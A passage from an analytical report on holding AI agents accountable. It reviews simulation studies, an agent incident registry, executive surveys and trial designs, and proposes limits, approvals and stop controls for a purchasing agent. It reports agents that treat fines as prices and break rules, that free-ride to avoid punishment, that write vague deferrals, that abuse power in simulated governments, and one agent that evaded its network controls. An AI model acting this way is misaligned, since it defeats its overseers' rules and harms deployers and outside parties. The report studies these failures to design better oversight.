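Finally, no model took part in both studies, and the opposite results for Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini suggest that the choice of model matters. Separating these explanations would require running both tasks on the same models and varying how much an agent gains from a violation. For now, written rules look most promising for single actions that are easy to recognise, and least promising for harm that builds up over many decisions. A runtime guard that checks actions one at a time has the same weakness, since no single production decision in the market needs blocking. Monitoring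 over time suits that kind of harm better.

### When a fine lowers compliance

Adding a penalty to a written rule can make agents less likely to follow it. When Okamoto and colleagues told the toner-buying agents that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell for seven of the 12 models and stayed at 100% for the other five. It fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B.

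The uncertified supplier was $2,400 cheaper, so an agent that compared only costs would break the rule unless the fine was certain. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents seem to have treated the fine as a price for being late.

The fines in the simulated market were much larger relative to the gain, and the agents repeatedly paid them. Even when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18% of the time, although the instructions in that version also said that the rule wasn't mandatory.

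Even a limit without a penalty can change what agents do. In a separate experiment by Abdullah X, agents requested shares of a computing budget, and software capped each request at 30 units. When agents could see the cap, requests for exactly 30 rose from 2 in 256 to 16 in 256 among those that needed less than 30 and had instructions to maximise everyone's welfare. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero. A company that tells its purchasing agent about a spending limit should probably add a similar instruction.

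Sanctions that work on people may also fail on agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which members of a group contribute tokens to a common pot. When members could pay to punish each other, people's final contributions rose by about 12 tokens, but those of language-model agents fell slightly.

Some agents avoid sanctions when they have the choice. *PAVE* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that didn't. Agents built on reasoning models chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

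A fine in these simulations is only a number in the agent's instructions, and it can influence the agent because someone has told the agent to pursue profit. This fits Kolt's point that financial rewards would work only on an agent designed to seek money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists other sanctions, such as restricting what an agent can do or excluding it from a network. These directly prevent further harm, so they can be useful even if the threat of them does not deter the agent.

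### Vague deferrals and simulated corruption

An agent can follow the wording of a policy and still defeat its purpose. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) tested a language model on 300 invented banking cases and allowed it to defer difficult ones to a person. A useful deferral explains what is missing and what would settle the case. Under a written policy alone, 27% of the deferrals were too vague to help, for example because they cited only the situation's complexity. When software applied fixed rules to the clear-cut cases and checked the model's reasoning in the rest, the share fell to 7%.

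Much of the improvement was automatic, because the software wrote its deferrals from templates that always received perfect scores. About 41% of the deferrals the model still wrote itself were too vague, so the model hadn't become any better at explaining. The difference between 27% and 7% could also be due to chance, because the model deferred few cases under the written policy.

Decision accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. But the answer key came from rules about the same risk scores, warning flags and missing information that triggered the software, so some of this gain was probably built in too. The study gives some support for taking easy decisions away from a model when a company can write down the correct rule. It gives little reason to expect this to improve the decisions left to the model, which are the ones a human approver most needs explained.

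*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) simulated governments, with agents in roles such as a treasury, a parliament and a court. It compared three stylised ways of dividing authority, and another language model judged whether the agents had abused their power. That model found abuse in 30% of GPT-5 mini runs in a mixed economy with an elected legislature, 75% in a federal system and 87.5% in a centrally planned one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 10%, 80% and 40%, in the same order.

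Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of authority matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. Their data don't support a conclusion this strong. Each combination had only 8 to 12 runs, so the true rate behind the 30% could be from about 7% to 65%. The three governments also had different agencies, economies and numbers of agents, so the differences can't be attributed to any particular rule. They claim that light safeguards help in some settings, but say they have not run their planned comparisons of individual safeguards.

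### From simulations to real agents

Most of these experiments study agents that gain something by breaking a rule. Many deployment failures are instead mistakes, which penalties on the agent do little to prevent. A runtime guard could limit the loss from a mistake, for example by blocking an unusually large order, so the results for guards are more relevant to these failures than the results for sanctions.

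The failure rates don't transfer to real deployments either, because the researchers designed most of the scenarios to tempt the agents. In Abdullah X's study, 12% of runs with no rule ended in a violation, or about 1,200 per 10,000. If only 2% of a real company's runs offered a similar temptation, the same behaviour would produce 24 violations per 10,000 runs. Even zero violations in 384 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, or 100 per 10,000 runs.

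A simulated guard is also harder to evade than a real one. Abdullah X's software controlled everything the agent could do, so the agent could not bypass it. The OpenAI agent that evaded its network controls in September 2026 had many more options.

Most of the models were small or inexpensive. Abdullah X also tested three higher-priced models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the scenarios with the strongest conflicts. These models broke the restriction in 40% of runs with no rule, and never with the detailed rule or the better guard. This is encouraging, but more capable models may be better at finding loopholes or recognising a test. Okamoto and colleagues placed their task in an ordinary workplace chat to make it look less like a test.

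There is more independent evidence for the problem than for the remedies. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reproduced a 2024 finding that language-model agents divide markets, but the evidence for the effect of their sanctions comes only from their own simulation. Replication needn't be expensive, since model use for all 5,280 runs in Abdullah X's study cost about $3.

Chen recommends that deployers run this kind of test with their own agents and rules, and repeat it whenever either changes. The company with the purchasing agent could simulate a few hundred orders with and without a new spending rule before relying on it. Simulating real catalogues and longer tasks would cost more than simulating Abdullah X's short scenarios, but probably much less than six weeks of review.

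## What the incident record shows and what a better study would measure

Simulations can isolate the effect of a rule, but they can't show how often agents fail at real companies. Measuring that rate requires records of real failures and of how much work the agents did. The main sources so far are public registries and surveys of executives, and both lack most of this information.

### The Agent Incident Registry

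Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures and court records, and found 602 candidates, of which 115 were duplicates. Every record needed a retrievable web source and a word-for-word quotation from it. They set aside another 52 leads that lacked this support.

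One person assigned or settled the labels. A second person checked every record with the existing labels visible, so the check could catch mistakes but can't show whether two people working separately would have agreed.

The most important label separates realised harm, where somebody suffered a consequence, from harm that a researcher only showed to be possible. The Replit deletion counts as realised harm, but EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability, doesn't because nobody documented harm to a customer.

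| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| An agent or other AI system failed with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Someone reported a vulnerability in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers demonstrated a weakness | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an attacker come closest to deployment failures as defined here. They include destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked the system to publish. Only 38 of the 92 involve a generative AI system that acted by itself, and 34 of those caused realised harm. Most of the others involve physical machines that don't run on generative AI.

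These failures are useful for designing agent tests. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, whose 1,054 test cases all involve an attacker hiding an instruction in the data that a tool returns. A company that tested its purchasing agent only on these cases would not learn whether the agent might misread a catalogue that nobody had tampered with.

### Autonomy and harm in the registry

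Kumar and colleagues also labelled each event by how much authority the AI system exercised. In an approval-gated event, a person had to confirm a consequential action. Replit's agent was semi-autonomous because it issued several commands without separate approval while working on a user's task. A bot that kept choosing and publishing posts without approval was fully autonomous.

Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, realised harm appears in 8% of the approval-gated ones and 54% of the fully autonomous ones. Splitting the records by how they became public weakens this apparent evidence that autonomy amplifies failures.

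| Autonomy in the event | Realised harm in all records | In real-use attacks and failures without an attacker | In vulnerability reports and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, events from real use usually involved harm, while vulnerability reports and demonstrations almost never did. The fully autonomous group has a high share of records involving harm mainly because 56% of its records come from real use, compared with 8% of the approval-gated records. When Kumar and colleagues gave every level the same mix of disclosure routes, using the full catalogue of 487, the shares involving harm became 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated systems,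 34% for semi-autonomous ones and 45% for fully autonomous ones. They warn against relying on these adjusted figures too, because the approval-gated group has so few events from real use.

Approval gates may still be useful. The approval-gated group may have only two failures from real use because approvers stopped the rest, and a harmful action that somebody refuses rarely makes the news. Few companies may run such agents, or security researchers may test them especially often. The registry can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't record how much each type of agent is used. With 32 harmful events against 2, fully autonomous agents would have 16 times the failure rate of approval-gated ones if both groups had completed the same number of runs, but only about a sixth of the rate if the autonomous agents had completed 100 times as many.

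The shares also depend on where the records come from. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm. Without that website, the overall share of records with realised harm rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%.

The registry has even less information about accountability mechanisms. For 390 of the 487 records, there is no information in the sources on whether any control worked or failed. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their counts to estimate failure rates or the effects of controls. NASA similarly warns that its voluntary aviation reports can't show how often incidents happen. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells agent-security products.

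Counts from broader databases can differ even more from the number of failures. The OECD's monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, so an entry doesn't require an agent to have failed. One entry, *European Companies Face AI Governance Gaps Amid Rapid Adoption* (2026), is about an opinion poll, with the worrying finding that most of the organisations couldn't quickly stop a malfunctioning AI system.

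### What executives report

Surveys can compare companies with and without governance, which a registry of failures can't. For *Responsible enterprise AI in the agentic era* (2025), the consulting and technology company Infosys surveyed 1,502 executives in seven countries in March and April 2025, all at businesses with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Infosys says the survey was online and anonymous. Anonymity may have made the executives more candid, but it makes their answers hard to check.

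Infosys asked respondents which types of AI incident their companies had experienced in the past two years, how severe the damage was on a seven-point scale, and how much money they had lost. Ninety-five percent reported at least one type, but the list was broad and included "lack of explainability" alongside privacy violations and security breaches. The survey also covered AI in general, and only 611 respondents answered a question meant for those who had heard of agentic AI.

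Infosys scored each company against its own standards for responsible AI and called the best ones leaders. Leaders lost about $10,700 per AI project, 39% less than the $17,600 other companies lost. But there were only 25 leaders. If the figure is a simple average across companies, one additional $2 million loss at a leader with ten projects would have closed the gap. Leaders also rated their incidents almost as severe as the next-best group did (3.9 compared with 4.0).

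In the same survey, however, companies with more than 25 people working on responsible AI had 16% higher losses than companies with smaller teams. Infosys suggests that larger teams oversee more projects and detect more incidents. That's plausible, but someone who discounts the unfavourable result for this reason should be just as suspicious of the favourable one.

Infosys estimates that companies spend 25% of their AI budgets on responsible AI, while incidents cost them 8%. The 8% is what companies lost with that governance in place, so the comparison is misleading as evidence against governance. If they would otherwise have lost 35%, the spending was worth it. The 8% also leaves out fines and damage to reputation.

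For *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), IBM asked about agents more directly, surveying 2,000 senior technology executives, mostly at large organisations, between January and April 2026. They reported an average of 54 agent incidents in the past year. IBM's press release defines an incident as an unintended or harmful occurrence that a person had to correct, so an error that nobody noticed wouldn't count.

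The press release claims that organisations with control built into their AI systems had 25% fewer incidents. According to the full report, these organisations also deploy 16 times as many agents as those that rely on manual governance. If both figures compare the same two groups and count incidents per organisation, the group with built-in control had 95% fewer incidents per agent. Governance alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Perhaps those organisations run many simple agents, or have so many that they miss most of the failures.

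IBM's governance score combined seven features: ownership, access controls, monitoring, override mechanisms, risk assessment before launch, rollback procedures and formal frameworks. Access controls and rollback can reduce losses without making anyone answerable, so we can't tell from the score how much ownership contributed. To join IBM's top group, organisations also needed cloud systems they could move easily and good tracking of AI spending, so they differed from the others in ways unrelated to accountability. IBM warns readers not to treat the report's associations as proof of causation.

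The survey counted an incident as severe if people took more than four hours to contain it. Containment time is a poor guide to the size of the loss, because a company could stop a faulty purchasing agent within five minutes and still be unable to cancel a $1 million order.

A later IBM survey has a different problem, because it asked about AI incidents in general and not specifically about agent failures. In September 2026, Censuswide polled 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Market Business News reports. Four in five said that an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. But only 35% were running agents in production, according to IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026), so at least 45% reported an incident despite having no agents in production. The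 survey also has almost no comparison group, because 98% had already assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level.

An IBM-sponsored 2025 study of data breaches also gives a figure without a comparison group. SecurityInfoWatch reports that among organisations whose AI models or applications had been breached, 97% lacked access controls for AI. If 97% of other organisations also lacked them, the figure would be no evidence that access controls help. If only 80% of the others lacked them, the odds of a breach would be about eight times as high for organisations without access controls.

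### Two biases in opposite directions

Even a large survey with a comparison group could be confounded. A company that appoints an owner for every agent probably also hires better engineers and gives its agents less access, so researchers would credit governance with preventing failures that these other practices prevented.

Better monitoring creates the opposite bias. Suppose one company's ungoverned agents cause 100 failures and the company notices 40. Another company's governed agents cause only 60, but the company monitors them closely and notices 48. The second company would record 20% more failures than the first, even though its agents caused 40% fewer.

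These biases don't necessarily cancel out, and their sizes are unknown. If a survey finds no difference between governed and ungoverned companies, governance could have a large benefit or cause modest harm.

The sponsors also have an interest in the answer. Infosys uses its report to promote its own responsible-AI services, and IBM (2026) published results from another survey in a release that also promoted a new platform for governing AI. This interest may affect which results they emphasise, even if their data are accurate. Infosys's executive summary mentions the 39% lower losses among 25 leaders but omits the 16% higher losses among companies with large teams.

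### Studies that could answer the question

A company that uses the same purchasing agent at 200 warehouses could run a much better study. It could pick 100 warehouses at random and appoint someone at each who must explain every bad order to the finance director, while the others carry on as before. Random assignment would spread skilled managers and difficult suppliers roughly evenly between the two groups.

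A better study should randomise warehouses instead of individual orders, because a manager who becomes more careful will probably set safer limits for every order. It should also test approval gates separately, by giving some warehouses an answerable owner, some a gate, some both and some neither. The company could then tell whether failures fell because a person had to answer for them or because the agent had to pause.

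Some companies won't want to leave half of their warehouses without an owner. They could instead assign owners to twenty warehouses a month, in random order, and each month compare the warehouses with an owner to those still waiting for one. They need to compare within the same month because the company might switch to a better model partway through, which would reduce failures everywhere. The comparison ends once every warehouse has an owner, so this design suits effects that appear quickly.

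Trials inside a company can't measure how liability to outsiders affects failures, but researchers could study this by comparing failure rates before and after a law takes effect. The EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI, now due in December 2027, will cover agents that screen job applicants but not most agents that buy office supplies. If failures among hiring agents fell by 30% after that date and failures among purchasing agents at the same companies fell by 10%, the difference would be some evidence that the law helped. The evidence would be stronger if the two rates had moved together for years beforehand. Companies may prepare early, though, which would make the law's effect look smaller, and any duty to report incidents could make failures appear to rise.

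Insurance claims could provide a record that deployers don't fully control, as workers' compensation claims did for factory injuries. They might also allow a fair comparison of companies with and without audit logs. If an insurer began requiring logs at each policy renewal, similar companies would become subject to the requirement in different months, mostly for reasons unrelated to their risk. But claims omit losses below the policy's excess and all losses at uninsured companies. A discount for good safeguards would also attract careful companies, which might have fewer failures even without those safeguards. Insurers would also have to record how many times each company runs its agents, since a company that doubles its use of agents will probably make more claims.

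### Counting failures the same way in both groups

Under any design, researchers should define failure before they see any results. They could use the format from Du and Chen's auditing method, in which the operator states the bad outcome as a condition that the records can confirm or rule out. For the purchasing agent, the condition could be an order that exceeded three months' normal use and cost someone money. The people who classify doubtful orders shouldn't know which warehouses had an answerable owner.

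Runs are a natural measure of exposure, as miles driven are for cars, but a governance layer can change what counts as one run. Suppose a warehouse places 1,000 orders of $12,000 and 20 go wrong. The company then requires approval for orders above $10,000, so staff split each one into two orders of $6,000. If 20 still go wrong, the measured failure rate falls from 2% to 1%. The company would notice the splitting if it also tracked failures per million dollars spent or average order size.

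Researchers should also use fixed bands for severity, such as losses below $1,000, from $1,000 to $100,000, and above $100,000. They should measure losses after all attempts to recover the money, and record whether the deployer or an outsider bore each loss, because under the incentive argument, accountability mechanisms should have a larger effect on losses to outsiders.

The hardest requirement is detecting failures equally well in both groups. Outside reviewers could examine the same share of runs in each group and estimate how many failures went undetected. In the earlier example, they would find that one company noticed 40% of its failures and the other 80%, and could calculate the true totals of 100 and 60. They could also ask suppliers in both groups about wrong orders.

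Audit logs are hard to test as an accountability mechanism because they also reveal failures. Researchers who kept logs for only one group would find more failures there. They could instead keep identical logs for both groups and let only one group's managers read them during the trial.

### How many runs a trial needs

Suppose agents without an accountability mechanism fail once in 10,000 runs, and researchers want to detect whether the mechanism cuts this to once in 20,000. They accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real halving (the power). If runs fail independently, the usual approximation is

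runs per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of the two failure rates) / (difference between them)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With these numbers,

7.84 × 0.00015 / 0.00005² ≈ 470,000

The trial would therefore need about 470,000 runs in each group, with about 47 failures expected in one and 24 in the other. The number of runs needed rises steeply as failures become rarer or the effect becomes smaller.

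| Failures without the mechanism | Failures with it | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per 10,000 | 10 per 10,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 0.5 per 10,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 per 10,000 | 0.91 per 10,000 | 18.5 million |
| 1 per million | 0.5 per million | 47 million |

The third row uses a 9% reduction, which is about how much a factory inspection reduces injuries. If accountability for agents has an effect of that size, detecting it will require a very large trial.

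A company with 10,000 runs a month would need almost eight years to complete the 940,000 runs for both groups in the second row. IBM's technology executives estimate that an AI model stays useful for about 14 months on average, so the company would probably replace its model about six times during the trial. A hundred such companies together could finish in a month, although a new owner might need more than a month to change anything. One large deployer could run a trial of common failures, but companies would have to pool their data to study rare ones.

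The trial would actually need more runs, because failures at the same warehouse aren't independent. One misleading catalogue page can cause forty bad orders, and one careless manager can cause many more. Suppose each group has 20 warehouses with 23,500 runs each, and the standard deviation of their underlying failure rates equals the average rate. The trial would then need roughly three times as many runs. Using more warehouses with fewer runs each would reduce this increase.

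### Rare failures and very large losses

A trial large enough to count failures can still be far too small to measure losses. Suppose 99% of failures cost $1,000 and 1% cost $1 million. The average failure then costs about $11,000, and the $1 million failures account for 91% of total losses. In the trial with 470,000 runs per group, the expected number of these large failures is only about 0.5 in the group without accountability and 0.25 in the other.

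The comparison would therefore depend on luck. Even if the mechanism halved failures of every size, there is about a 13% chance that large losses would occur only in the group that had it, and it would then appear to have greatly increased losses. To detect a halving of large failures, which occur once in a million runs, the trial would need 47 million runs per group, as the last row of the table shows.

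Auditors face a similar limit when they check one system. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) studies calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, a calibrated model is right 99% of the time when its stated confidence is 99%. Wang proves that if a model's error rate is ε, auditors need roughly 1/ε cases with known correct answers to detect miscalibration of about that size. For a model that errs once in 10,000 cases, that means about 10,000 cases, so models become harder to audit as they improve.

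Measuring the miscalibration takes more work than detecting it. With randomly chosen cases, the number needed grows as 1/ε², or on the order of 100 million for the same model, ignoring constants. If auditors can choose which cases to test as they go, the number grows only as 1/ε, which brings it back to roughly 10,000. Wang also shows that without known correct answers, an auditor may misjudge calibration badly no matter how many cases it examines, even if it is a very capable model.

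This preprint, by a single independent researcher, concerns stated confidence rather than financial losses, so its formulas don't give the size needed for a trial of accountability. But auditors looking for rare failures have a similar problem, as the earlier example of a 500-run trial showed. Reviewers who only ask a second model whether an order looks sensible may miss mistakes that a delivery note would reveal.

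Reviewers would also get a much better estimate of large losses for the same effort if they examined every order above $100,000 and a random 1% of the rest, then counted each failure in the random sample as 100. This wouldn't help much with a loss made up of many small orders, such as the one from the misleading catalogue page, unless reviewers also looked for repeated purchases of the same item.

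Researchers could also count near misses, which are far more common than large losses. But a fall in near misses would be weaker evidence than a fall in large losses, because the two may have different causes, and a mechanism could then reduce the first without reducing the second.

### Results that would support each view

If autonomy amplifies failures unless someone must answer for them, accountability should reduce failures most among agents that act alone. Suppose having an answerable owner cuts failures from 10 to 5 per 10,000 runs among autonomous agents, but only from 4 to 3.8 among agents whose orders a person approves. That would be good evidence for this hypothesis. If failures halved in both groups, accountability would still be worth having, but it would not be proportionally more effective for autonomous agents.

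If failures fell only at warehouses with approval gates or runtime guards, and naming an owner made no difference, the engineering explanation would look much stronger. Supporters of accountability could still argue that companies need an incentive to install guards. A trial that assigns the guards can't test that claim.

To show that an accountability mechanism prevents few failures, a study needs a precise estimate of its effect that is close to zero. A result that isn't statistically significant is not enough. Suppose a trial counts 47 failures without the mechanism and 40 with it, over the same number of runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 44% fall to a 30% rise, so the trial would not show whether the mechanism prevents many failures or few. If the counts were 4,700 and 4,650, the interval would exclude any fall of more than about 5%, which would be strong evidence that this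 mechanism prevents few failures.

Testing the critics' other claim, that governance delays useful work, requires separate measurements, such as orders delivered on time and weeks spent waiting for launch. Both views could be partly right, since a gate can reduce failures and still do more harm than good.

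## How to design accountability for AI agents

A company that wants to use a purchasing agent next month can't wait years for a trial to show how well accountability works. It has to decide now who will answer for the agent, for which actions, to whom, on what evidence and with what consequences. Supporters and critics of governance may find it easier to agree on these choices than on whether accountability reduces failures in general. For example, someone who thinks approval gates mostly waste time and someone who favors strict accountability could both want a manager to approve a $1 million contract but not every box of pens.

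### Who should answer

Developers and deployers tend to hold each other responsible. Model developers told Mohanty that responsibility belongs "closest to where the agentic action is being performed", which usually means the deployer. They say they can't see how customers use their agents, and that contracts often forbid them to look. Deployers reply that developers design the guardrails and decide how customers can use the agents.

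A common approach in law and economics is to give each duty to whoever can prevent the failure at the lowest cost. Suppose 200 companies use the same agent, and it sometimes reads a price per box as a price per item. The developer could fix this for $200,000, while adding a $3,000 check at each company would cost $600,000 in total, so the developer should do it. The companies, however, should set the spending limits. Each knows what its warehouses normally use and can set a limit for perhaps $500, or $100,000 in total. The developer would have to study every customer's stock, which at $5,000 each would cost $1 million.

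For the purchasing agent, this principle gives roughly the following duties:

- The model's developer tests for known errors, fixes them, and warns customers about failures it has seen elsewhere.
- The firm that built the agent around the model supplies a runtime guard, a log and a stop control that works.
- The deployer sets the limits and permissions, and appoints the people who supervise the agent.
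- The employee who asks for an order gives the right quantity and budget.

The principle is harder to apply after a failure. A supplier that loses money on forty wrong orders would have to find out whether the model, the agent's software or the spending limit was at fault before it knew whom to sue. A simpler default is for the deployer to compensate outsiders, then recover the money from the developer if the developer was at fault. Mohanty reports that the Reserve Bank of India has suggested a similar rule for financial firms, which would remain liable for their customers' losses.

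This default fails if the deployer can't recover anything. Suppose the misread prices cost the 200 companies $5,000 a year each, and the developer's standard contract makes them bear the whole loss. Together they lose $1 million a year, but the developer's only reason to spend $200,000 on the fix is to protect its reputation. Contracts should therefore let deployers recover losses from faults that only the developer can repair. Small deployers may need the law's help to get such a term.

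The same reasoning suggests that companies should hold people accountable for what they control. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which sells invoicing software, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that whoever owns a process should be accountable for it. The executive who approves an agent's role would answer for its design, while an employee who reviews one unusual order would answer only for the decision she was really able to make.

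### The purchasing agent's limits and approvals

Suppose the company's agent places 10,000 orders a month, worth $3 million. As in the earlier example, 20 go wrong, and the errors cost $10,000 in total. The errors on two large orders cost $3,000 each, and the other 18 cost $4,000 in total. The head of purchasing owns the agent and answers to the finance director.

The runtime guard enforces four limits:

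- The agent can spend up to $10,000 on one order without approval, and only with registered suppliers.
- It can't buy more than three months' normal use of any item within 30 days, counting all orders together.
- All the company's agents together can spend at most $150,000 a day.
- It can't change a supplier's bank details. A person verifies those changes through a separate process, as ITPro also suggests.

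The limit on each item matters because an agent can repeat a bad order that is within its spending cap. Suppose the agent misreads a catalogue and orders 100 boxes of toner forty times, at $50 a box. Each order costs $5,000, so a cap of $10,000 per order would allow all of them, and the company would spend $200,000. If the company normally uses 100 boxes a month, the item limit blocks the fourth order, after the company has spent $15,000. The limit also stops staff from avoiding approval by splitting a large order into small ones, at least within the same month.

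The company requires approval for orders above $10,000, for nonreturnable goods above $2,000, and for any contract longer than a year. Suppose 150 orders a month meet one of these conditions. At ten minutes each and $40 an hour, reviewing them costs $1,000. Waiting for approval costs another $5 per order in late deliveries, or $750. If the approvers prevent half of the $6,000 in losses from large orders, requiring approval saves a net $1,250 a month. Reviewing all 10,000 orders would cost about $67,000, far more than the agent's mistakes do.

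Approvers must catch 29% of the losses for the gate to break even. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused only 14% of dangerous commands, and if approvers did no better, the gate would cost more than it saved. This is a good reason to keep the queue short and assign it to someone who knows about purchasing.

### Stopping the agent and reporting failures

The head of purchasing can suspend the agent without asking anyone. If the agent is worth $10,000 a week, the value used earlier, an unnecessary suspension costs about $1,400 a day, which is reasonable for letting her act on a suspicion. The stop control withdraws the agent's credentials, because a message telling it to stop can fail, as it did with OpenClaw.

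An agent that works around the clock places about 14 orders an hour, or more than 80 if nobody is able to stop it during six hours overnight. The company therefore needs a deputy on call, and it should test every few months how long a suspension takes. Clerks also need to know how to place urgent orders by hand, or the owner will hesitate to suspend an agent that keeps the warehouse stocked.

The log should let someone outside the purchasing department reconstruct any order, and the company should keep it for at least as long as suppliers can dispute an invoice. The owner reports to the finance director within one working day if any of these things happens:

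- A failure costs more than $1,000 after attempts to recover the money.
- A supplier or anyone else outside the company loses money.
- The guard blocks the same kind of action three times in a week.

She immediately tells any outsider who may be affected, so that they can stop a shipment. If the fault may lie in the model or the agent's software, she also tells the developer. The last trigger is meant to catch near misses.

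After a serious failure, the owner has to explain why the limits allowed it, and the cap for each order falls to $5,000 until she has dealt with the cause. The finance director doesn't penalise her for an honest mistake that she reported on time, but concealing one would count against her. This should preserve most of the incentive to report. The lower cap is still inconvenient, though, and she might describe a $1,100 loss as a $900 one to avoid it, so the finance director could check a few small losses at random.

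### Measuring failures and delay

A company that measures only failures will keep adding controls, and one that measures only speed will keep removing them. Adding up the costs of both makes the trade-off visible:

monthly cost = losses after recovery + reviewers' time + cost of delay

The gate cuts losses from $10,000 to $7,000 but adds $1,750 for reviewing and waiting, so the total cost with the gate is $8,750. Guards and logs have costs too, which the company should include when it decides whether to keep them.

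The finance director should also see figures that the total doesn't show, including failures per 10,000 orders, the share of losses that fell on outsiders, how long failures went unnoticed, how long orders waited for approval, and how many good orders the approvers refused. Wilczek also suggests watching for an increase in supplier queries, since an agent can look productive while creating work for other people.

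### Removing controls that catch nothing

Every control gets a review date, say six months after it starts. If nobody can show by then that the control is worth its cost, the company removes it.

A gate that has caught nothing may be unnecessary, or its approvers may not be paying attention. Two of the practitioners in ITPro's article treat an override rate near zero as a warning of rubber-stamping, though careful approvers can also have a rate that low. The company can tell these cases apart by secretly adding fake bad orders to the queue and cancelling any that get through. If approvers miss most of the fake orders, the company should repair the gate or replace it with a tighter limit. If they catch most, real errors are probably rare.

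The company can then estimate the most that the gate is likely to save. If something hasn't happened in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After six months, the approvers have checked 900 real orders. If they found no bad ones, they would probably find at most one in every 300 orders, or one every two months. If catching a bad order saves $3,000, the gate saves at most $1,500 a month, less than the $1,750 it costs. The company could then stop requiring approval for ordinary large orders.

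It should still require approval for long contracts. If one bad contract could cost $1 million, catching one in ten years would save an average of more than $8,000 a month, so 900 clean orders are very little evidence of whether an approval gate is worthwhile. For a loss of this size, reviewers should check whether approvers catch the fake contracts and whether a cheaper control would work as well.

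Removing a gate may also make employees write their requests less carefully, since they know no one will check them. The company could first remove the gate at a random half of its warehouses and compare losses there with losses at the rest.

Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose a similar approach in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*. An agent starts by making recommendations, then shares the work with people, then carries out limited tasks under review, and finally acts alone within set policies, moving to each new stage only after it has proved reliable. They illustrate this with an agent that answers customers' emails, which they say is not an empirical evaluation. Nobody has shown that making agents earn their autonomy reduces failures, although it seems sensible.

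The company should extend an agent's authority separately for each kind of task, because ten thousand good orders for paper don't show that the agent can negotiate a contract. A new model has no record, so after the developer changes the model, the agent should go back to the lower cap for its first thousand orders or so.

### Matching the mechanism to the failure

The purchasing agent can fail in ways that call for quite different mechanisms.

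| Failure | Example | Most suitable mechanisms | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible internal error | The agent orders too much paper, and the supplier takes it back | A log, regular review and a named owner, with no approval gate | Small errors can add up before anyone looks |
| Irreversible internal loss | The agent signs a bad three-year contract | A runtime guard, and an approval gate for the few actions that can't be undone | The approver may miss the problem, and the guard covers only actions that someone foresaw |
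| Harm to third parties | A small supplier makes goods for an order that the company then refuses to pay for | Liability, insurance and a duty to tell the people affected | Victims may not notice the harm or be able to prove its cause, and the deployer may be unable to pay |
| Failure spanning several organisations | The agent relies on false stock figures from a supplier's agent and books a haulier through a third agent | Agent identities, shared incident reports, and a contract that says who investigates | Each organisation holds only part of the record, and identities help little until most companies use them |

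Responsibility is hardest to assign when a failure spans organisations. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out that responsibility can get lost each time one agent delegates to another, because companies rarely specify who answers for the second agent. They recommend access that expires when the task ends, so that an agent far down the chain can't keep using a forgotten permission.

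They also report that machine identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. Most of these aren't AI agents, since the count includes ordinary service accounts and software keys. But at that ratio, a company with 500 employees would have more than 40,000 credentials, too many to appoint an owner for each. Appointing an owner for each workflow, such as buying stock or paying invoices, is much more practical.

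Researchers from several countries and AI companies reached similar conclusions about sharing responsibility in the *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). They list ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including minimal permissions, traceable identity, the ability to interrupt an agent, and human oversight. They conclude that no single party can make agents reliable, and that methods for multi-agent systems are among the least mature. They also judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. This supports the case for stronger incentives, but it is expert judgement rather than a measured effect of accountability.

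### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but most of them don't apply to ordinary purchasing agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that the Act treats an agent built on another company's model as two separate things. The model's provider has one set of duties, the agent's provider has another if the agent is high-risk, and the agent's deployer has a third. ("Provider" is the Act's term for the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name.)

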